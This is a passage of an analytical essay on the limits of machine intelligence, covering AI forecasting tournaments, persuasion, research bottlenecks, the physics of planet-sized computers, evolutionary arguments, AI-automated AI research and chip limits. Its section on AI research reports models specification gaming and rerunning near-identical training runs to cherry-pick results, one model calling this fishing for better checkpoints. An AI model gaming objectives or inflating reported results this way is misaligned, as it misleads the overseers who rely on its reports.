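A score of −0.26 is like giving an event a 69.8 per cent chance when the professionals give it 70 per cent, and the difference could easily be luck. The questions and the bots change every season, so the scores in the table aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap closed within a year. Individual professionals still did slightly better than individual bots, and in the summer four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

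Another comparison is less convincing. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how those people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, and that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but its objection is reasonable.

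Some systems may also have copied the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the market price they were shown. We would expect this if the prices were already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy.

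One result from November suggests otherwise. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters beat the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, with an average Brier score of 0.086 against 0.101. (These scores assume a result in Alaska, which was undecided. With the opposite result, they would be 0.108 and 0.130.) So there may have been room to improve on the market's forecasts of elections, which are Narayanan and Kapoor's example. But 16 races on one night are a small sample, and a single national swing can affect all of them.

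#### Level with people, or on the way past

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July, the blogger Scott Alexander treats forecasting as a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. He argues that they may be right about other skills too if AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, but that they are probably wrong if it keeps improving. He expected to have a good idea of which was happening within a year.

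The results since then fit both possibilities. On 20 August, a bot led the summer round of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he thought a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best forecasters, but now thinks it is close. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that AI equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions, and asked how well this would carry over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

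*AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further and counts Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions as already false or soon to be. This seems premature for forecasting, where they predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained teams. On Metaculus, AI hasn't yet done better at all. A lead of several points over a few seasons would be good evidence against their prediction.

Even if no forecaster can be very accurate, a better one could still achieve a lot. A casino can't predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, but with an edge of 2.7 per cent on every bet, it almost always makes money over a year. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander attributes such results partly to an AI's ability to search hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices. When Alexander asked whether the AI could do it again,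 the founder said no, because it had already taken the easy money.

#### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to test, since no responsible researcher would let an AI talk people into seriously harming themselves. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* tested whether language models could persuade people, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticise those tests. In some, people only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, agreeing had a small cost, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. A model could do very well on such tests and still be unable to persuade anyone to do something dangerous, so tests like these can't settle the prediction, whatever their results.

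Chaos in the brain wouldn't protect people much from being persuaded in conversation. A salesperson doesn't need to predict what a customer will think in ten minutes, because the customer's reactions show what to try next, much as a player can nudge a pinball after each bounce.

Narayanan and Kapoor could also be underestimating what a machine could do with many conversations, even if they are right about any single one. Suppose that one person in a thousand can be talked into sending money to a stranger, and that no amount of skill raises this number. A con artist who makes 20 calls a day would find a victim about every 50 days, while software that holds a million conversations a day would find a thousand victims a day.

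### Waiting for the experiment

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued against the idea that AI could improve itself explosively. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that the bottleneck is currently our environment, not our brain. Chollet holds that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that most human intelligence is stored in our civilisation. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he accepts that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but argues that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part soon makes another part the bottleneck.

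Suppose that developing a new battery takes 100 weeks, half of it thinking and half of it testing. A mind that thought a thousand times faster would still need just over 50 weeks. In general, if thinking takes up a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. With s = 0.9, even infinitely fast thinking gives only a tenfold gain.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because engineers had to keep each round of driving safe before they could expand it. Drugs and economic policies have the same problem, since testing them means experimenting on people. New inventions can also take a long time to become useful. Factories got little benefit from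 electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers Chollet's complaint that people treat intelligence as a superpower with "almost supernatural capabilities". He says this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. He adds that the civilisation of 2017 could seem to have magic to someone from 1517.

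These two comparisons support different sides. Early humans and chimpanzees both lived in Africa with much the same materials, so the difference in what they eventually built must have a lot to do with their brains. But people in 1517 had essentially the same brains as people in 2017, and the difference between them came from five centuries of accumulated knowledge and tools, as Chollet would expect. A better brain seems to have mattered enormously, but only after a very long delay. The delay could be much shorter for a mind that began with everything people have written down.

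### Where extra ability pays

A better mind should gain most at self-contained tasks where it can check its answers at once, without waiting for the outside world. Mathematics is one example, as the recent AI proofs show, and chess is another. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, while the best programs are rated around 3600 on their own lists. The human and program lists aren't strictly comparable, but a 700-point lead means an expected score of about 98 per cent. Even in chess, the gains shrink as play gets close to perfect. The strongest programs mostly draw with each other unless the organisers start them from unbalanced positions.

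Extra ability probably adds little to each decision in noisy tasks, such as forecasting elections. It can still help a lot when there are many decisions, as for a casino, or when the forecaster can also influence what happens.

When experiments limit the speed of research, a better mind can save time by choosing them well. Suppose a drug trial takes a year and one candidate drug in ten works. A company that tries them one at a time needs ten years on average to find one that works. A mind that could pick candidates with a one-in-two chance of working would need only two. With enough money and volunteers, many copies of the mind could also run trials side by side. But they couldn't find out this year whether a drug is safe to take for 20 years, unless they found an early sign that reliably predicted the answer.

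Thinking can sometimes replace an experiment. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and AI can now predict many shapes in minutes. But the AI had to learn to do this from well over 100,000 shapes that people had already worked out in laboratories.

Large projects usually mix all these kinds of task, so it is hard to guess how much a better mind would speed them up. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that hardly anyone tries to estimate this. Some forecasters expect superhuman AI to invent molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch says people have thought carefully about how good the AI might be, but not about how hard these technologies are to develop.

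Epoch proposes that a few researchers choose a specific technology and estimate how long a given number of AI workers, with a given speed and skill, would take to develop it. To answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, Epoch suggests starting with a billion AIs that are only as good as top human experts. If they could build the technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, we would at least know which further abilities to argue about.

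This kind of estimate has worked before. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation to show that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The equation is v = u ln(m₀/m₁), where v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass with and without fuel. Reaching orbit takes a v of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses on the way up. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, u is about 4.4 kilometres per second, so a single-stage rocket has to weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty. With gunpowder, u is at most about 1 and the ratio is at least about 12,000, so even a cleverer engineer would have needed a different fuel.

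Epoch admits that it chose successful examples, and that the record would look worse if we could see all the failed attempts. It knows of only one public estimate of the kind it wants, by Damon Binder. He designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system's capacity could double within weeks. That would remove energy as a bottleneck fairly quickly, but only after the robots had been built.

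## Can larger or stranger minds be found, built and run?

Even if physics allows a mind, someone has to find the design and pay to build it, and the finished mind has to work. Very large minds might not work even if someone built them. In many arguments about the space of possible minds, a design counts as available once nothing in physics forbids it. Epoch's exercise takes a similar shortcut by starting with a billion AIs that already exist.

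### Forty million cycles to the far side

Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth. If the parts run at one gigahertz (a billion cycles a second), each completes about 40 million cycles before a signal from the far side arrives.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, studied such machines, which their enthusiasts call Jupiter brains. He measures the delay with the ratio

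S = length / (signal speed × cycle time).

For a human brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a cycle of 1 millisecond, which gives S = 1. Signals travel more slowly than that along most of the brain's connections, and his later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a range of 0.1 to 10. So a signal takes very roughly one cycle to cross the brain. If the brain had the planet's ratio instead, with cycles of 1 to 10 milliseconds, the crossing would take between 11 hours and five days.

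If all its parts have to stay in step, a larger machine has to run more slowly. To keep S near 1, a machine running at a gigahertz can't be more than about 30 centimetres across, and one as wide as the Earth can't run faster than about 25 cycles a second.

The human mind as a whole acts on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres before signals travelling at the speed of light took too long to cross it. A planet-sized mind could therefore answer a question about as quickly as a person does. The delay would matter only if its parts thought much faster than we do, but that speed is presumably the reason to build one.

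### One mind or a society

Sandberg suggests organising a large mind in layers. In people, fast low-level systems handle most of seeing and moving, and slower systems step in when needed. We still experience ourselves as one mind, even though some of what we do begins several hundred milliseconds before we are aware of it. He conjectures that a mind with more layers could be much larger and have much longer delays while remaining unified at the top level.

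Whether we should call the result one mind depends on how much its parts do between messages. Suppose that each region of the planet runs a copy of a human mind. At normal speed, a message takes 0.08 seconds to reach the far side and return, a delay nobody would notice in conversation. If the copies run a million times faster, the same delay feels like 22 hours to them. They are then like two people who exchange one letter a day, whom we would count as two minds.

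One mind turns into a society gradually, with no exact threshold speed. Messages between regions could also be far richer than ours, since a region could send a record of everything it had learned that day. A fast planet-sized machine might then be more unified than any human society but less unified than a brain. In Bostrom's terms, much of its advantage would be collective. It would be very good at checking a million separate cases, but its size would help little on a problem where each step depends on the one before.

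### Getting rid of the heat

A computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. In space, with no air or water to carry the heat away, a sphere of radius R has to radiate it. If the sphere produces P watts per cubic metre, its temperature T settles where heat produced equals heat radiated:

(4/3)πR³P = 4πR²σT⁴, so R = 3σT⁴/P,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8.

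The brain produces about 14,300 watts of heat per cubic metre. A sphere that produced heat at the same density, and lost it only by radiating from its surface, could have a radius of only 11 centimetres at body temperature. At 3,600 kelvin, above which Sandberg expects molecular matter to melt, the radius could be 2 kilometres. A planet-sized sphere at that temperature could produce only about 5 watts per cubic metre, roughly 1/3,000 of the brain's figure. Pumping coolant to large external radiators would help, but the pipes take up space and so lengthen signal delays.

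However, heat limits the density of computation much more than the total amount. An Earth-sized sphere at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, would radiate about 2 × 10^17 watts. That is the heat of 10^16 human brains, over a million times as many as there are people.

Running circuits more slowly can even increase the total amount of computing a machine can do. For one proposed kind of low-power circuit, Sandberg calculates that reducing the speed to 3 per cent of the original cuts the heat a thousandfold. The machine can then be a thousand times wider, with a billion times the volume, and do about 30 million times as much computing per second.

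His most detailed example, Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It stays at 4 degrees above absolute zero by relying mainly on reversible computing. Each processor has about 100 links, and only one in a hundred of these is long, but the wiring still takes up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. The processors form a layer 1.35 kilometres thick around a ball of cable. Wiring also takes up a lot of space in large animal brains, though proportionally less than in Zeus.

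Bradbury (1999) objected to solid designs like this in a mailing-list message, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*. He wrote that a solid brain the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all of a star's power, and that it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. The alternative is to spread the computer out around the star. Sandberg's version is a swarm of separate machines at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun. By his figures, it could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus. But a message between distant parts would take 11 minutes on average, so the swarm could be a single mind only if it thought very slowly.

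### What evolution's success shows

These designs are of little use to someone who doesn't know what to run on them. Suppose designing a mind took only 40 yes-or-no choices. That would allow about a trillion possible minds, and a million chips, each testing one mind per hour, would need 125 years to test them all. Real designs involve far more than 40 choices, so a search can succeed only if good designs are common or partial successes lead towards better ones.

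Evolution produced human minds without aiming to, which suggests that at least one of these conditions holds. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that if a blind process could produce human-level intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to as well.

We couldn't have observed evolution failing to produce intelligence. Intelligence might evolve on one in a thousand suitable planets, or on only one in 10^20. If the universe has enough planets, intelligent observers exist in either case, and evolution succeeded in all of their histories. So it isn't clear that our own history favours either rate.

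The answer depends on an unresolved question about how to reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for theories with more observers, so it favours the first theory by a factor of 10^17. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of the observers who actually exist, so our existence supports the two theories about equally. The self-indication assumption preserves the inference from evolution, but it also implies that we could conclude that the universe is enormous without looking at it, because an enormous universe would have more observers. Many philosophers find that hard to accept.

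Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that this kind of selection affects less. Crows and octopuses are not our ancestors, so we could exist even if they had stayed stupid. Their abilities suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to fairly good problem-solving isn't extremely unlikely. They aren't evidence of how likely earlier steps were, such as the first cells, because we share those steps with them.

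Timing gives another clue. In a model by the physicist Brandon Carter, intelligence requires several steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the habitable period. With five such steps in 5.5 billion years, the average gap is about 900 million years. Apes have existed for only about 25 million years, so the step from ape to human was probably not one of these slow steps.

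Given this, I think the inference is reasonable for the last stages of the development of human intelligence but weak for the earliest ones.

It also isn't direct evidence about minds better than ours, which evolution has never produced. And engineers can't just rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that matching the number of neurons in evolution's history would be infeasible even after another century of improving chips at the historical rate. As a rough illustration, suppose that 10^25 neurons were alive at any time over a billion years, and that each takes 1,000 operations per second to simulate. Simulating that history in one year would take 10^37 operations per second. Today's chips would need about 10^24 watts to do this, or one four-hundredth of the Sun's output. Any practical search therefore has to be much more efficient than evolution's.

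### A few deep ideas or many small ones

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated what such a search would be like. Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence might depend on a small number of deep insights, and that a single team with those insights could build an AI that improved itself and quickly overtook everyone else. Hanson thought that intelligence, like most technology, would improve through many small innovations in many places, and that knowledge would matter more than architecture. He therefore expected that no team could get very far ahead, because most of what it used would come from others.

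The two views can predict the same total progress. A thousand improvements of 1 per cent multiply to a factor of about 21,000, and so do three improvements of about 28-fold. But someone who secretly found one of the three large improvements would be about 28 times ahead, while finding one of the thousand small ones would give a lead of only 1 per cent.

Experience since then partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One fairly simple kind of network, trained in much the same way, works for language, pictures, proteins and mathematics, which looks more like the few general ideas Yudkowsky expected. But these networks became capable only after training on a huge amount of human knowledge, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability while adding many small refinements, as Hanson would expect. A large undiscovered idea could still exist, but nobody has yet needed one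 to make rapid progress.

How far self-improvement can go also depends on how many improvements there are to find. Yampolskiy thinks a self-improving mind will very likely find many at first and fewer with each generation. The EA Forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* gives sorting as an example. QuickSort (1959) was a great advance on BubbleSort (1956), but later methods such as Timsort (2002) are only slightly better.

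Yampolskiy's expectation is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it, and shrinking gains don't necessarily lead to a ceiling. If the first generation doubles a mind's efficiency, the next adds 50 per cent, the next 25 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds a factor of 4.8. If the gains are instead 100, 50, 33, 25 per cent and so on, the mind is five times as efficient after four generations and 101 times after 100, and its efficiency grows without limit. Both sequences start with gains of 100 and 50 per cent, so we couldn't tell from the early results of self-improvement which one we were in.

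The post's author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, admits that the argument about algorithms is the weakest part of the case. Commenters pointed out that people learn from much less data than AI does, so better learning methods must exist. The author would be "a bit surprised" if researchers had missed something huge for 40 years. But as with the 3SUM algorithm, failing to find something better in 40 years is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

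### Can AI do the searching?

If AI systems could look for better designs themselves, human failures would matter even less. Current systems can already do parts of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported this year that Sol had carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a rather vague prompt. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* asked models to train a network to recognise small pictures with 94 per cent accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Claude Fable 5 stood out both at the task and at "specification gaming", which means satisfying the literal wording of a goal without doing what was intended.

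Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a training technique, giving each model 3,000 hours of chip time. The standard was a recent method invented by humans, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and after correcting for this, Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent. Most of the remaining gain seemed to come from older methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

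Both models also made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best ones. If a method's score varies randomly by about one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, even if the method does nothing. The models' notes show that they understood this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

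Newer models had probably been trained on the human paper, but they still couldn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the human method without mentioning it. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

This was a demanding standard, though, because Epoch compared one attempt by each model with a human method that became known because it worked. Many human teams have presumably used 3,000 hours of chip time on ideas that failed, and their average result might also be close to zero.

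Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two questions from unpublished human research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original projects rejected both resulting papers. A second model, running on different software, failed in much the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the study team recorded its predictions before the runs. Two questions are a very small sample, and the judges had already worked out their own answers to them.

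### The pace of improvement

These failures date from the middle of a year in which AI improved very quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI completes half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

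The results are worse where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. This result is probably more relevant than the 27-hour figure to the search for new kinds of mind, because a large part of that search is deciding what is worth trying.

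METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the increase to help from AI. On those figures, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. The twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

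Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. This is some evidence against Yampolskiy's expectation, at least for now. Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a year of doubled pace fits both of the sequences above, with or without a ceiling.

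All of this also concerns improvements to the current design. A faster search among designs close to today's models might never find the stranger minds that would fill the gaps in maps of known minds, just as evolution kept improving neurons but never produced metal wires.

### Are chips nearly as good as they will get?

A team that found a better design would still have to build and run it, and electricity would limit its size. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that used a gigawatt would have an electricity bill of about $440 million a year, which a large company can afford. A machine a thousand times larger would use $440 billion of electricity a year, nearly 30 per cent of the world's total. Beyond that, more computing would have to come mostly from better chips and software.

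Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that AI chips have little room left to improve. He starts from the point that computation is physical. A chip has to move numbers from memory to where it does arithmetic, which is often harder than the arithmetic itself. He thinks that the performance of AI chips for their price peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time changes, such as storing numbers with 8 bits instead of 16, and then with 4. Since steady progress in AI has needed exponentially more computing, he expected scaling to keep working for perhaps one or two more years.

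An example shows why memory matters so much. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and fetch 8 × 10^12 bytes a second from memory. It has to do 125 operations with each byte to stay busy. A language model writing for one user does only about two operations with each weight before it needs the next. If each weight takes up one byte, the chip spends over 98 per cent of its time waiting for memory. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can use each weight it fetches for all of them.

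Some evidence about recent chips supports Dettmers. In *The Reticle Limit*, Anderson (2026) puts the real hardware improvement in a new generation of chips at 47 per cent, though its maker advertised it as 30 times better than the last. The machines that print chips can cover only a limited area at once, so makers can't simply print larger chips.

Dan Fu, who works on chip software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers's essay a week later. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he says that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' capacity, and that running finished models often uses less than 10 per cent. He also says that the models available at the time had been trained on older chips, so they didn't yet show the effect of newer ones.

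The two papers' conclusions differ less than their titles suggest. Full use of the same chips would make training at most five times faster, and running a model that now uses 5 per cent of their capacity could become at most 20 times faster. These gains of about one order of magnitude would keep progress going for a while, but they don't show that chips themselves can improve much further. Forethought's much larger estimate relies on moving to another kind of chip.

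Dettmers doubts that this would be enough to match the brain's density. Commenting on LessWrong as tim_dettmers, he wrote that silicon packed as tightly as the brain would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture it even if it didn't. He may be right about silicon, but a mind housed in a warehouse doesn't need to be as compact as a brain. He still sees current AI as useful, writing in *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) that with AI agents, a year of engineering and experiments now takes weeks or even days.

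Faster thinking does less to speed up manufacturing. George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complicated as a mobile phone, complains in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) about wrong parts, chips that warp in the oven and three-week boat trips from China. He writes that a chip takes three months to make, so an AI that redesigned its own hardware overnight would still have to wait three months to try it.

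Data could also run short. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* supposes that companies have already used a tenth of all books and web pages. Using the rest would then increase the data only tenfold, and because models need exponentially more data for steady gains, that would improve them only as much as the previous tenfold increase did. Practice problems that a computer can mark ease the shortage in mathematics and programming, but they help less with choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

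### Brain-like chips and living neurons

Neuromorphic chips copy the brain more closely than ordinary chips do. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, which avoids some of the waiting that Dettmers describes, and their artificial neurons use energy mainly when they fire. One of the largest such systems, Intel's Hala Point from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses up to 2,600 watts. That is about 10,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain uses. Intel says the system can run 20 times faster than biology, and adjusting for that speed reduces the gap to about 500 times. Such chips have done well at small tasks with sparse signals, but no leading AI model runs on them.

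Other researchers use real neurons. In 2022, the Australian company Cortical Labs and its collaborators reported that a dish of about 800,000 human and mouse cells had learned to play the video game Pong slightly better than chance. The cells received a predictable signal when they hit the ball and a random one when they missed. In 2025, the company began selling a computer for about $35,000 that contains human neurons and can keep them alive for up to six months. Neurons are very efficient, but they have some of the limits that a machine was supposed to escape. They need feeding, they fire slowly, and what they have learned is lost when they die because nobody can yet copy it to another dish.
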